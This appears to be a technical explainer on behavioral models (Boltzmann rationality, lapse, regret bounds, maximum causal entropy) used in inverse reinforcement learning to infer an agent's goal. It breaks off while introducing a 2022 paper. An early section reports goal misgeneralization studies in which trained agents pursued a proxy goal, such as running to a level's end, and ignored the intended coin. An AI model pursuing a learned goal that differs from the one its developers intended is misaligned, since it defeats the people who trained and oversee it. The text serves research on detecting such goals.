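# Noise and rationality models for inferring an agent's goal from its behavior

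## From a hypothesized goal to a predicted action

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of inferring an agent's goal from its behavior. The agent might be a commuter, a foraging bee or a neural network that steers a robot. An observer watches it act, lists some goals it could have, and asks which best explains the behavior. To compare the goals, the observer has to predict what an agent with each goal would have done in the same situation. Noise models and rationality models are the assumptions that turn a hypothesized goal into a probability for every action, including bad ones, since real agents make mistakes.

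Ng and Russell (2000) gave the problem its first formal treatment in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. They assumed the observed behavior was optimal, and foresaw using the method to discover what reward a natural system optimizes. Lecture slides from McGill University (2024) give bee foraging and songbird vocalization as examples. Baker, Tenenbaum and Saxe modeled how people infer one another's goals. In their model, the observer expects others to plan approximately rationally and reasons backwards from the action to the goal. Economists have long estimated preferences from choices in much the same way, as Rawat and Rust (2026) show in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of the two fields. The largest published application they know of estimated travelers' route preferences from 110 million Google Maps trips.

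Researchers now apply the same reasoning to AI systems. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to reach an object of a particular color and shape in small mazes. They then offered each agent 276 pairs of objects and recorded which object it reached first over 100 episodes per pair. For language models, *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models* (2025) describes IRL as a tool for probing the reward models produced by training on human feedback. People who study AI systems have an advantage over people who study bees, because developers usually know exactly which reward they trained a system on. However, the system may still have learned a different goal.

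### A robot with two possible goals

Suppose a robot was trained in mazes where a coin always lay at the exit, and it became good at getting there quickly. Its goal may be to reach the coin or to reach the exit. Its training runs fit both goals equally well.

The example simplifies real experiments. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent on CoinRun, a simple video game, with the coin always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin elsewhere, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end. An agent trained in mazes with cheese always in the upper right corner likewise went to that corner after the cheese was moved. Shah and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, reproduced the CoinRun result. The ambiguity came from the training levels. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at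 random in 2 percent of them, the agents went for the coin far more reliably.

A *state* s is the agent's situation, here the layout of the maze and the robot's position. An *action* a is something the agent can do in that state, such as turning left. A *reward function* R gives a numerical score to states and actions. From here on, "goal" means a reward function. The coin goal rewards reaching the coin, and the exit goal rewards reaching the exit. A *policy* π is the rule by which the agent acts. The policy may be random, so π(a | s) is the probability that the agent takes action a in state s.

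Rewards often arrive late. A left turn earns nothing in itself; it is good or bad because of where it leads. The *value* of an action, Q(s, a), takes this into account. It is the total reward an agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and acts as well as possible from then on:

Q(s, a) = expected value of [ R(s, a) + γ × (the highest Q available in the next state) ]

The discount factor γ, a number up to 1, gives less weight to rewards further in the future. An action is optimal in a state if no other action there has a higher Q, and an optimal policy takes only optimal actions.

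To find out which goal the robot has, the observer needs a *test*, which consists of a situation the observer chooses and a decision about what to record. In *Modern Bayesian Experimental Design*, Rainforth, Foster and colleagues (2023) call the part that experimenters control the "design" and what they then observe the "outcome". Langosco and colleagues ran such a test on their CoinRun agent, which might have learned either to move right or to move to the wall at the end of the level. They made the wall permeable. An agent seeking the wall should stop there or come back to it, but theirs carried on through the wall all 114 times that it got that far.

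Two tests of the maze robot will serve as running examples. In both, the robot stands at a junction on a ring-shaped corridor and must turn left or right, and the observer records only that turn. The robot gains 10 units for reaching its target and loses 1 unit for each meter traveled, with no discounting. In test A, the ring is 11 meters around, the coin is 5 meters to the left, and the exit is 5 meters to the right, so each is 6 meters away by the longer route. In test B, the ring is 12 meters around, the coin is 4 meters to the left, and the exit is 6 meters away in either direction.

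| Test | Goal | Q(left) | Q(right) | Advantage of left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | coin | 5 | 4 | +1 |
| A | exit | 4 | 5 | −1 |
| B | coin | 6 | 2 | +4 |
| B | exit | 4 | 4 | 0 |

The distances are needed only to calculate the last column, which shows how strongly each goal favors a direction. In test A, the two goals weakly favor opposite directions. In test B, the coin goal strongly favors going left, while the exit goal favors neither direction.

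### The behavioral model

Suppose the observer runs test A and the robot turns left. Bayes' rule gives the probability that it has the coin goal:

P(coin | left) = P(left | coin) × P(coin) / [ P(left | coin) × P(coin) + P(left | exit) × P(exit) ]

P(coin) and P(exit) are the *priors*, the observer's degrees of belief in each goal before the test. If both are one half, they cancel, and the observer's updated belief depends only on the *likelihoods*, P(left | coin) and P(left | exit). Each likelihood is the probability of the observed behavior if the agent had that goal.

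The coin goal sets the value of a left turn at 5 and of a right turn at 4, but it doesn't determine how often the robot turns left. With that goal, a flawless robot would turn left every time, a clumsy one perhaps nine times in ten, and one with a fault that reverses its steering commands hardly ever. All three are consistent with the table, so the observer must choose a rule that leads from values to choices before calculating P(left | coin) and the posterior probability on the other side of the equation.

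Skalse and Abate (2024) call this rule a *behavioral model* in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. It maps each reward function R to the policy π_R that an agent with that goal would follow. The likelihood of action a in state s is then π_R(a | s). For a whole run through a maze, the observer multiplies the probabilities of the successive actions. The environment's transition probabilities are the same under every goal, so they cancel when the observer compares goals.

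Choosing a likelihood is awkward when the agent is a trained network. Langosco and colleagues name two candidates when they write down a posterior over their agents' goals. The first, a popular one, makes the probability of a trajectory proportional to the exponential of its total reward. The second is to train a new network to maximize R and observe its behavior. This is arguably the right choice for an agent that was itself trained this way, since it would reproduce the method's characteristic mistakes as well as its successes. But it requires at least one training run for every goal under consideration, which they judge intractable in practice. Observers therefore use a formula, which may or may not match how the agent behaves.

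A behavioral model includes assumptions about what the agent knows and which actions are open to it, as well as about errors in carrying out those actions. Steinhardt and Evans give the example of someone who walks to a café that has already closed. An observer who assumes that the walker knew the opening hours will conclude that the person wanted something else, such as a stroll. An observer who assumes that the walker didn't know them can conclude from the same action and the same candidate goals that the person wanted a drink.

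### Why perfect optimality fails

Under perfect optimality, the simplest behavioral model, the agent always takes the best action. In test A, a robot with the coin goal then turns left with probability 1, and a robot with the exit goal turns right with probability 1. A single observation therefore appears to be enough to tell which of the two goals the robot has.

Suppose that the robot does have the coin goal, but on its first run it slips and turns right. Under perfect optimality P(right | coin) is 0, so Bayes' rule gives the coin goal a posterior probability of exactly 0 and the exit goal a posterior probability of exactly 1. No later evidence can restore the coin goal, because each update multiplies its probability of 0 by a new likelihood. On the next 99 runs the robot turns left. A left turn has probability 0 under the exit goal, so that goal is now impossible as well and Bayes' rule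 gives 0 divided by 0. The observer cannot infer either goal, even though the robot headed for the coin in 99 runs out of 100.

Rawat and Rust describe the same obstacle in economics and call it statistical degeneracy. The optimal policy generally picks a single action in each state, so the model cannot explain why people in the same observed state routinely choose differently. Economists therefore assume that each person's choice also depends on something the observer cannot see, which gives every feasible action a positive probability.

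The longer the behavior, the more likely an observer who assumes perfect optimality is to reject the true goal. A robot that errs on one step in a hundred gets through a 100-step maze without error only about 37 percent of the time, so this observer rejects the true goal in the other 63 percent of runs. Replacing the zero probability of a mistake with a tiny one doesn't help much. If the observer sets the chance of a wrong turn at one in a million, one wrong turn in test A counts as evidence of nearly a million to one against the goal the robot actually has. The inference depends both on how probable the observer assumes mistakes are and on which mistakes the observer assumes are more probable than others.

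Perfect optimality also doesn't predict which action an agent will take when several are equally good. In test B, a robot with the exit goal does equally well turning either way, so both turns are optimal, and so is any random mixture of them. Predicting its turn requires an added rule for ties. An even split is a natural choice, but optimality doesn't require it.

People seem to make this kind of inference easily. Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, note that 18-month-old infants will help an adult whose plan they have just seen fail. In one of the paper's examples, an agent wants a blue gem behind locked doors. It uses its first key on a door that brings it closer to the gem, but it should have collected two other keys first, so it gets stuck. An observer can still tell that the agent wanted the blue gem. Methods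 that assume agents act optimally, or that their goals are always achievable, are poorly suited to inferring this, because the agent plans badly and never gets the gem.

The usual replacement is Boltzmann rationality, in which the probability of an action rises smoothly with its value and never reaches zero.

### How much a test can reveal

An observer can also use the behavioral model before the robot moves, to choose which tests to run. With time for only a few, the observer wants the tests that will reveal the most about the goal. The standard measure is *expected information gain* (EIG), the average amount by which a test will reduce the observer's uncertainty. *Optimal experimental design* (2024) traces the use of EIG as a criterion for choosing experiments to a 1956 paper by the statistician Dennis Lindley.

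Uncertainty here means entropy, measured in bits. For a question with two possible answers, one of which has probability p, the entropy is

h(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

which is 1 bit when p is one half and 0 when p is 0 or 1. An observer who gives the coin goal and the exit goal equal priors starts with 1 bit of uncertainty, so no test can be worth more than that.

Computed directly from this definition, EIG requires the observer to imagine each outcome, update on it, and average the entropies that remain. There is an easier way. EIG equals the mutual information between goal and outcome, which is symmetric: what the outcome reveals about the goal, on average, is what the goal would reveal about the outcome. Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011), in *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning*, use this to rewrite the quantity in terms of predictions.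 Write p_coin for the probability of a left turn under the coin goal and p_exit for its probability under the exit goal. With equal priors,

EIG = h( (p_coin + p_exit) / 2 ) − ½ [ h(p_coin) + h(p_exit) ]

or, in words, the entropy of the average prediction minus the average entropy of the predictions. The value is high when the observer cannot say what the robot will do but could say so confidently if told its goal. Houlsby and colleagues describe this as looking for the question on which the hypotheses disagree most. If one goal makes a left turn certain and the other makes it impossible, the test is worth the full bit. If both goals give the same prediction, it is worth nothing, however uncertain that prediction may be.

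Without the subtraction, an observer would test the agent wherever its behavior is hardest to predict, even if that behavior reveals nothing about its goal. *Toward Information Theoretic Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Gould and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates this problem with a simulated expert moving about a grid of 36 squares. Some squares were mud, water or lava, with rewards unknown to the observer, who could choose the square where the expert would start its next demonstration. One corner was a "jail" that the expert could never leave. Every action there has the same effect, so the expert picks among them at random, and its choices reveal nothing about mud, water or lava. An earlier selection rule, which favored the most unpredictable actions, chose the jail every time. The jail's EIG is zero, because all the candidate rewards predict the same random behavior there.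 In the experiments, selecting squares by EIG left less uncertainty about the rewards than the earlier rule or random selection did.

Their procedure also needs a behavioral model. To score a starting square, they draw candidate reward functions from the observer's current beliefs, use the behavioral model to compute the policy that an expert with each reward would follow, and simulate demonstrations from these policies. They then compare how probable each demonstration is under the reward that generated it with how probable it is on average across the candidates. In the maze robot example, p_coin and p_exit also come from the behavioral model, so whether test A or test B scores higher depends on the noise that the observer assumes.

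This dependence is general. *Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design* (2026) describes the standard framework, in which the experimenter first assumes a likelihood and then selects a design. Rainforth and colleagues consider some reliance on a model arguably unavoidable, because the experimenter is reasoning about data not yet collected. They add that the method works only as well as the model matches the process that generates the data, and that a heuristic choice of experiment can do better when nobody can build an accurate model.

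## Boltzmann rationality and its rivals

Boltzmann rationality makes the probability of each action rise exponentially with its value:

P(a | s) = exp(β Q(s, a)) / Σ_b exp(β Q(s, b))

The sum runs over every action b available to the agent in state s, so the probabilities add up to 1. The *rationality coefficient* β sets how strongly the agent favors higher-value actions. At β = 0, the agent ignores value and picks uniformly at random. As β grows, it picks the best action more often, and in the limit it always does, splitting ties evenly. The name "Boltzmann rationality" comes from physics, where the Boltzmann distribution has the same form and 1/β corresponds to temperature. Economists call the formula multinomial logit, and machine-learning researchers call it softmax.

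With only two actions, the formula depends on nothing but the difference in value between them. If Δ is the advantage of turning left, the robot turns left with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−βΔ)). For the two goals, the advantages of +1 and −1 in test A and of +4 and 0 in test B give these predictions:

| β | Test A, coin: P(left) | Test A, exit: P(left) | Test B, coin: P(left) | Test B, exit: P(left) |
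|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0.98 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 0.99 | 0.01 | above 0.999999 | 0.50 |

Under Boltzmann rationality, the inference no longer fails when the robot slips and turns right on its first run, then turns left on the other 99. At β = 1, each right turn in test A divides the odds of the coin goal by e, about 2.7, and each left turn multiplies them by e. The second run cancels the slip, and after all 100 runs the odds favor the coin goal by e⁹⁸ to 1.

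### Three derivations

The psychologist R. Duncan Luce proposed in 1959 that the relative odds of two options do not depend on what else is on offer. Someone who picks tea twice as often as coffee when those are the only drinks should still pick tea twice as often as coffee when there is also juice. This property is *independence of irrelevant alternatives*. To get a formula from it, take one option as a yardstick and let w(a) be the odds of choosing a over the yardstick. By the axiom, the probabilities in any set of options stand in the same ratios as these weights. Since they must add up to 1,

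P(a) = w(a) / Σ_b w(b)

Helzner (2026), in *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization*, a study of how to measure the consistency of a decision maker's choices, points out that the axiom does not specify how weights depend on values. The exponential is an extra assumption. One way to defend it is to require that only differences in value matter. A fixed increase in value must then multiply an option's weight by the same factor, whatever the option's starting value, and the continuous functions with that property are exponentials, w(a) = exp(βQ(s, a)). If weights were instead equal to values, a robot with the coin goal would turn left in test A with probability 5/9. Raising the prize from 10 units to 20 would change that to 15/29, although left would still be better by 1 unit.

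Economists usually start from *random utility*, in which the unseen influence on a choice is a noise term z(a) added to the value of each action. The agent always takes the action with the highest Q(s, a) + z(a). McFadden (1972), in *Conditional Logit Analysis of Qualitative Choice Behavior*, gave this approach its standard form. As Bierlaire sets out in *Derivation of the logit model*, the noise terms must be independent of one another and must all follow the same extreme-value distribution. Suppose the chance that a noise term falls below x is exp(−exp(−βx)), and suppose the noise on action a happens to equal x. Action a then wins if the noise on every other action b is below x + Q(s, a) − Q(s, b). Multiplying those chances together and averaging over x gives

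P(a) = ∫ β e^(−βx) exp(−K e^(−βx)) dx, where K = Σ_b exp(β[Q(s, b) − Q(s, a)])

Substituting t = e^(−βx) turns this into the integral of e^(−Kt) from zero to infinity, which is 1/K. That is the Boltzmann formula.

The choice of noise distribution matters mostly for large mistakes. Normally distributed noise gives the probit model, which predicts almost the same choice probabilities as the Boltzmann model when two options are close in value. But when one action is better by 10 units and β = 1, the Boltzmann model puts the chance of a mistake at about 1 in 22,000, while normal noise with the same variance puts it at about 1 in 57 million. An observer who sees such a mistake would draw very different conclusions under the two models, and choices between options of similar value would not have shown which model was right.

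The third derivation starts from what the observer doesn't know. Herbert Simon argued that people *satisfice*, meaning that they settle for an option that is good enough. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, model such an agent as one whose expected reward falls short of the best available by some amount d. Many probability distributions over actions have that shortfall. The principle of maximum entropy picks the most spread-out of them, on the grounds that any other would build in information the observer lacks. The task is to maximize −Σ p(a) log p(a), subject to Σ p(a) = 1 and Σ p(a) Q(s, a) = Q_max − d. With a multiplier μ for the first constraint and β for the second, setting the derivative for each p(a) to zero gives

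−log p(a) − 1 + μ + βQ(s, a) = 0

so p(a) is proportional to exp(βQ(s, a)). The rationality coefficient is the multiplier on the value constraint, and each shortfall corresponds to exactly one β. In test A, a robot that loses 0.27 units per turn on average has β = 1, and one that loses 0.5 units has β = 0.

This result is weaker than it may seem because the derivation fixes only the average loss, whereas Simon's agent accepts anything above its threshold and rejects everything below it. The derivation justifies using the Boltzmann formula when an observer knows only the average loss, but it isn't evidence that agents actually choose this way. Random utility does describe a mechanism for choice, but it yields this formula only for one shape of noise.

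A variant of the third derivation allows for habits. Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, describe an agent that maximizes expected reward minus a penalty for straying from a default policy π₀. The solution multiplies each exponential weight by π₀(a | s). Suppose the agent's default is to turn left 80 percent of the time. With the exit goal, the two turns in test B are equally good, so it turns left in 80 percent of runs. An observer who ignored the default would take this as evidence for the coin.

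### Three models that share a formula

In tests A and B the robot makes a single choice, so the value of an action has one clear meaning. For longer runs, researchers apply the exponential formula to three different quantities, and the resulting models can give different results.

Skalse and Abate reserve the term "Boltzmann-rational" for a policy that uses the optimal values Q, as above. These values assume that the agent will act optimally after the current step, even though it can make mistakes at every step.

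*Maximum causal entropy* changes what the agent maximizes. Besides its reward, the agent receives a bonus at every step equal to 1/β times the entropy of its choice, measured in natural logarithms. The best policy for this combined objective again has the exponential form, but with "soft" values in place of the optimal ones:

Q_soft(s, a) = expected value of [ R(s, a) + γ V_soft(next state) ]

V_soft(s) = (1/β) log Σ_b exp(β Q_soft(s, b))

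P(a | s) = exp(β [Q_soft(s, a) − V_soft(s)])

These are the *soft Bellman equations*. The ordinary Bellman equations use the maximum Q in the next state in place of V_soft. When one action is much better than the rest, V_soft nearly equals that maximum. When n actions tie for best and the rest are far worse, V_soft exceeds it by about log(n)/β.

Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call this method the most popular formulation of IRL. They derive it by finding the most random policy that matches the demonstrator's average totals on a list of features, such as distance traveled or time spent on grass. The multipliers on those constraints are the weights of a reward function. "Causal" means that the entropy of each choice depends only on what the agent could know at the time.

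Rawat and Rust show that economists derive the same equations from random utility. An agent that looks ahead knows it will see its future noise terms before choosing, so it values extra options, because the best of several noisy draws tends to be higher than any one of them. The entropy bonus in that derivation is the expected value of rewards the observer cannot see, whereas in IRL it is a direct preference for acting randomly. Rawat and Rust find it unclear why anyone should have such a preference.

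The first two models give different results in a small example. Suppose the robot can reach its target by a ledge or through a courtyard. The ledge is worth 6 units if the robot makes no mistakes, and the courtyard is worth 5. On the ledge, the robot must next pick one of four moves. One is right, and each of the other three drops the robot to the ground and loses it 10 units. In the courtyard, all four moves are equally good. Take β = 1 and no discounting.

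| | Ledge | Courtyard | P(ledge) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal values | 6 | 5 | 0.73 |
| Soft values | 6.0001 | 6.39 | 0.40 |

An observer who uses optimal values expects the robot to take the ledge most of the time. If the robot instead maximizes causal entropy, it will take the courtyard in about 60 percent of runs, and the observer will look for something the robot wants there. The two models' predictions converge as β rises. At β = 5, they give the ledge probabilities of 0.99 and 0.97.

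Skalse and Abate defend causal entropy with a similar case. A traveler with limited attention may prefer a direct train to a slightly faster route with connections to miss. They suggest that the entropy bonus roughly captures this reasoning. In the ledge example, causal entropy favors the courtyard, as expected, but because the courtyard has four good moves rather than because a fall from the ledge is dangerous. V_soft can never fall below the best available value, so the soft value of the ledge is slightly *above* 6 even though three of the four moves there are disastrous. Raising the penalty for a fall from 10 units to 1,000 would barely change the robot's choice, and the robot would favor the courtyard just as easily if the penalty were only 5 units.

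The third model applies the exponential to whole trajectories, so a complete run has a probability proportional to exp(β × its total reward). Gleave and Toyer prove that this gives exactly the same behavior as maximum causal entropy when actions have deterministic outcomes. In the example, there are four courtyard runs worth 5 units each, one ledge run worth 6, and three falls of negligible weight, so the ledge again has a probability of 0.40.

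The two differ when outcomes are random. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), a robotics text, uses the plain exponential form only for deterministic environments, and multiplies it by the probability of the random outcomes in other environments. Even with that correction, when β = 1 the value of a gamble is the logarithm of the average of exp(value) over its outcomes, so one very good outcome dominates however bad the others are. Levine (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, traces this serious problem to the way values pass backward from each step to the one before.

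Suppose an agent can take a sure 5 units or toss a coin for a gain of 10 or a loss of 100. The gamble loses 45 units on average. The winning run has weight ½e¹⁰ and the safe run has weight e⁵, so the trajectory model predicts the gamble with probability 0.987. It also predicts that the agent will almost always win the toss. Gleave and Toyer describe the error as letting the agent choose how chance events turn out for a small fixed penalty, which no real policy can do. An observer who applies this model to an agent in a noisy world would therefore infer from its caution that it doesn't much want the prize. Maximum causal entropy instead uses the average value of the gamble and predicts that the agent almost never takes it.

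### Cases that strain the model

In the Boltzmann model, the probability of a mistake depends on how much utility the agent loses by it, not on how hard the mistake is to see. A chess player can lose a queen by leaving it where the opponent can take it at once, or by overlooking a combination five moves deep. If both mistakes lose the same utility, the model gives them the same probability, although most players make the second far more often. The model also predicts too many mistakes when options are close in value but easy to compare. Given a choice between 20 dollars and 20 dollars and one cent, nearly everyone takes the extra cent, but with any β low enough to allow for ordinary mistakes, the model predicts a nearly even split.

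A Boltzmann model with a fixed β can badly mislead someone trying to infer a goal. Suppose a maze robot that wants the coin enters a corridor with a dead end hidden around the corner, and loses 10 units of reward as a result. At β = 1, the model gives this wrong turn a probability of about 1 in 22,000 if the robot wants the coin, so it treats the turn as overwhelming evidence for almost any goal that made the corridor attractive. An observer could give each situation its own β, lower where the right answer is harder to find, but would then need a theory of what the agent finds hard.

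Luce's axiom causes a different problem. Suppose someone paints a line down the middle of the right-hand corridor in test A, and the observer now counts its two lanes as separate actions. With the coin goal and β = 1, the probability of a left turn drops from 0.73 to 0.58, because there are now two options worth 4 units and one worth 5. With the exit goal, it drops from 0.27 to 0.16. A left turn now favors the coin by a factor of 3.7 instead of 2.7, even though nothing about the robot has changed.

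*LESS is More* (Bobu, Scobee and colleagues, 2020) tested this duplicates problem on people. Participants saw a grid with an obstacle in the middle and chose a path around it. In one version, each side had a single best path, and 47.5 percent of participants went left. A second group saw the same grid with two more paths on the right, each as short as the first. If each right-hand path is as attractive as the original, the odds of left against any one of them are 0.475 to 0.525, and the Boltzmann model predicts that 23 percent will go left. In the experiment, 41 percent of the 37 people in this group went left.

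Their own model divides the exponential weight of each path by a measure of how many similar paths there are:

p(path) ∝ exp(reward of path) / (total similarity of all paths to it)

Three near-copies then share roughly the weight of one, and the prediction stays at 47.5 percent. A statistical test rejected the Boltzmann prediction but not this one. With 37 people, the test could not have detected a modest error, but the Boltzmann prediction was off by 18 percentage points. Both models missed a slight preference for one of the three right-hand paths. The problem is more common than the experiment might suggest, because robots and people move through continuous space, where most paths have countless near-copies. A path through a narrow gap between two obstacles has few, so the Boltzmann model assigns it too low a probability. To correct for this, the observer must decide which features make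 two paths similar and how quickly similarity fades with distance.

In a random utility model, duplicate options violate the assumption that noise is independent across options, because whatever makes the right-hand corridor look good at a given moment makes both of its lanes look good.

The axiom does at least make the model testable. Taking the ratio of two probabilities cancels the sum in the denominator and leaves

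log [ P(a) / P(b) ] = β [Q(a) − Q(b)]

Under the Boltzmann model, log-odds must add up across pairs because value differences do. Suppose an agent picks a coin over a gem in 73 percent of trials, a log-odds of 1, and the gem over a key in 88 percent, a log-odds of 2. It should pick the coin over the key in 95 percent, a log-odds of 3. The experimenter can check this without knowing β or any of the values, provided that both stay the same from one pair to the next. With 24 objects, the model must fit the choice rates for all 276 pairs using only 23 numbers.

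Without such comparisons across choice sets or a hypothesis about the values, the model has no content, because setting Q(a) = log P(a) / β fits any set of nonzero probabilities in a single situation exactly. The comparisons take a lot of data, as Luce recognized. If the agent's true rate of choosing the coin is 95 percent, 100 trials determine the log-odds only to within about half a unit either way. If the agent chooses the coin in all 100 trials, there is no finite estimate of the log-odds.

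### The rival models

Perfect optimality is the limit of Boltzmann rationality as β goes to infinity. Jeon and colleagues write it as a set of constraints requiring the chosen option's reward to be at least as high as that of every other option. Each observation eliminates the goals that violate a constraint and leaves the relative odds of the others unchanged, except where the observer has added a rule for ties.

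A *lapse* model adds mistakes that have nothing to do with value. With probability 1 − ε the agent takes a best action, and with probability ε it picks at random from all n actions:

P(a | s) = (1 − ε) × [1/m if a is one of the m best actions, otherwise 0] + ε/n

Reinforcement-learning researchers use a closely related rule, the ε-greedy policy, to make agents explore during training. In the version Rawat and Rust describe, random picks come only from the suboptimal actions, so the same ε produces more mistakes.

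Suppose the robot has the coin goal and turns the wrong way in 5 percent of runs of test A. A lapse model with a lapse rate of 0.1 and a Boltzmann model with β = 2.94 fit this equally well, since both give odds of 19 to 1 for the correct turn. In test B, the difference in value between the two turns is four times as large. The lapse model still predicts the wrong turn in 5 percent of runs, but in the Boltzmann model the odds against it rise to 19⁴ to 1, or about 130,000 to 1. Now suppose the robot turns right once in test B, which is the wrong way for the coin goal. The exit goal gives that turn a probability of one half in either model, so the turn favors the exit by a factor of 10 under the lapse model and about 65,000 under the Boltzmann model.

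The lapse model also gives an agent that anticipates its own lapses a reason to avoid the ledge. With ε = 0.1, the robot falls in 7.5 percent of attempts. If the penalty for a fall is 10 units, the ledge is still worth 5.25, more than the courtyard. If the penalty is 20 units, the ledge is worth 4.5, and a robot that allowed for its lapses would take the courtyard instead. The size of the penalty matters here, as it does for the anxious train traveler, whereas it hardly matters under maximum causal entropy.

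A bound on total *regret* makes a weaker claim than any of these. Regret is the value an agent loses by not taking the best action, and the model requires only that the losses over a series of T choices stay within a budget B:

Σ_t [ max_b Q(s_t, b) − Q(s_t, a_t) ] ≤ B

The agent may use the budget in any way. It can make all its mistakes in the first few runs, as a learner might, or repeat the same mistake every time it reaches a certain junction. For a robot with the coin goal, the models compare as follows.

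| Model | Wrong turns in 100 runs of test A | Wrong turns in 100 runs of test B | Distinctive prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect optimality | 0 | 0 | No mistakes, however long the series |
| Boltzmann, β = 2.94 | about 5 | about 0.0008 | Mistakes become exponentially rarer as they cost more |
| Lapse, ε = 0.1 | about 5 | about 5 | Ruinous mistakes are as common as trivial ones |
| Regret of at most 10 | 0 to 10 | 0 to 2 | None on frequency, but losses never exceed the budget |

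Several wrong turns in test B would be strong evidence against the Boltzmann model but no evidence against the lapse model. If a robot instead erred often in test A but never in many runs of test B, that would be strong evidence against the lapse model and none against the Boltzmann model.

Only the regret bound allows for an agent that consistently prefers the worse of two actions. Suppose the left-hand route to the coin is 5 centimeters shorter, so that going right adds 0.05 units of regret, and the robot goes right 100 times in a row. Its total regret is 5, well within the bound. In the Boltzmann and lapse models, a better action is always at least as probable as a worse one, so this streak is close to impossible if the goal is the coin. An observer using either model would conclude that the robot's goal was something on the right.

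Because of that tolerance, the observer needs many runs to eliminate a goal using the bound. Ten runs of test A cannot produce a regret above 10 under either goal, so with this budget they eliminate neither. After 99 left turns and one right turn, the regret is 1 under the coin goal and 99 under the exit goal, so the observer can discard the exit. While both goals remain possible, the bound gives no likelihoods, so the observer cannot apply Bayes' rule or calculate how much information a test would yield. To get probabilities from the bound, the observer must also assume how the agent spreads its losses. Fixing the average loss and assuming maximum entropy gives Boltzmann rationality again.

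## Choosing the temperature

The observer has to choose a value for β, or for its inverse, the temperature, before the Boltzmann model can give any probabilities. Watching the agent for longer doesn't determine this value, because doubling β has the same effect on behavior as doubling all the rewards.

### Careful agents and small stakes

If every reward and cost becomes k times as large, so does the value of every action, since a value is an expected sum of rewards. Dividing β by k then leaves the exponent in the Boltzmann formula as it was:

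(β / k) × k Q(s, a) = β Q(s, a)

If every reward is multiplied by a positive constant and β is divided by the same constant, soft values scale with the rewards and every choice probability stays the same. For example, a robot with β = 2 that loses 1 unit per meter behaves exactly like one with β = 1 that loses 2 units per meter and gains twice the prize. No amount of behavioral data can therefore distinguish a careful agent from a careless one with proportionally more at stake.

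Virk, Amaglobeli and Syed (2025), in *Blind Inverse Game Theory*, study this ambiguity in two-player zero-sum games, where an observer infers the payoffs from how both sides play. They show that multiplying the reward weights and the temperature by the same factor leaves the predicted play unchanged. To remove the ambiguity, they fix the overall size of the weights in advance. The observer first estimates the ratio of weights to temperature, which the players' choices determine, and then uses the fixed size to separate the two. The answer is unique as long as the game offers enough variety and the players don't choose uniformly at random.

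If the observer assumes the wrong size, the estimated temperature is wrong by the same factor, but the relative weights are unaffected. In simulations, Virk and colleagues assumed sizes from a tenth to ten times the true one, and the error in the relative weights stayed low throughout. An observer who only wants to know how an agent trades one thing off against another can therefore choose any size.

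Comparing two separate goals under a single β is riskier. Suppose the robot is on the 11-meter ring of test A, with the coin 5 meters to the left and a gem 4.5 meters to the left. Turning left shortens the trip to the coin by 1 meter and the trip to the gem by 2. At β = 1, a robot that wants the coin turns left in 73 percent of runs, and one that wants the gem does so in 88 percent. If the observer sees 88 left turns in 100 runs, the odds are about 760 to 1 in favor of the gem. But a robot that wants the coin and has β = 2 also turns left in 88 percent of runs. The odds of 760 to 1 come entirely from the assumption that a meter of travel matters equally to both robots and that both are equally careful.

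Some predictions don't depend on the value of β. For the coin goal, the log-odds of a left turn must be four times as large in test B as in test A. The direction a goal favors doesn't depend on β either, so test A can distinguish the coin goal from the exit goal without a precise estimate of β.

Researchers usually put all candidate goals on a common scale, but the choice of scale is an assumption too. Helzner gives the best possible outcome a utility of 1 and the worst a utility of 0. Other researchers represent each goal as a vector of weights and fix the vector's length. The two conventions can lead to different predictions. For example, one goal might reward only red tiles, while another rewards red tiles and penalizes blue ones equally. If both vectors have length 1, the gap between the best and worst tile is 1 for the first goal and 1.41 for the second. Under a shared β, the predicted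 log-odds between those tiles are then 41 percent larger for the second goal, whereas Helzner's convention would make them equal. Helzner considers estimates of β comparable only within a design where every choice draws on the same set of outcomes.

### Why a low guess is safer

Suppose the scale is fixed and the observer has to guess β. Take two robots that both want the coin. The careful one turns left in all ten runs of test A. The careless one has a true β of 0.2 and turns left in only four of its ten runs. That is not unusual, since a robot with this β makes more wrong turns than right ones in 26 percent of such series. With equal priors, the observer reaches these conclusions:

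| Assumed β | Careful robot (10 left, 0 right) | Careless robot (4 left, 6 right) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 7.4 to 1 for the coin | 1.5 to 1 for the exit |
| 1 | 22,000 to 1 for the coin | 7.4 to 1 for the exit |
| 5 | 5 × 10²¹ to 1 for the coin | 22,000 to 1 for the exit |

An observer who underestimates the careful robot's rationality still favors the right goal but takes longer to become confident, whereas one who overestimates the careless robot's rationality becomes almost certain of the wrong goal.

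*The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues, 2022) supports this asymmetry with three propositions. The paper is about people who give feedback to a robot, but the mathematics applies to any agent.

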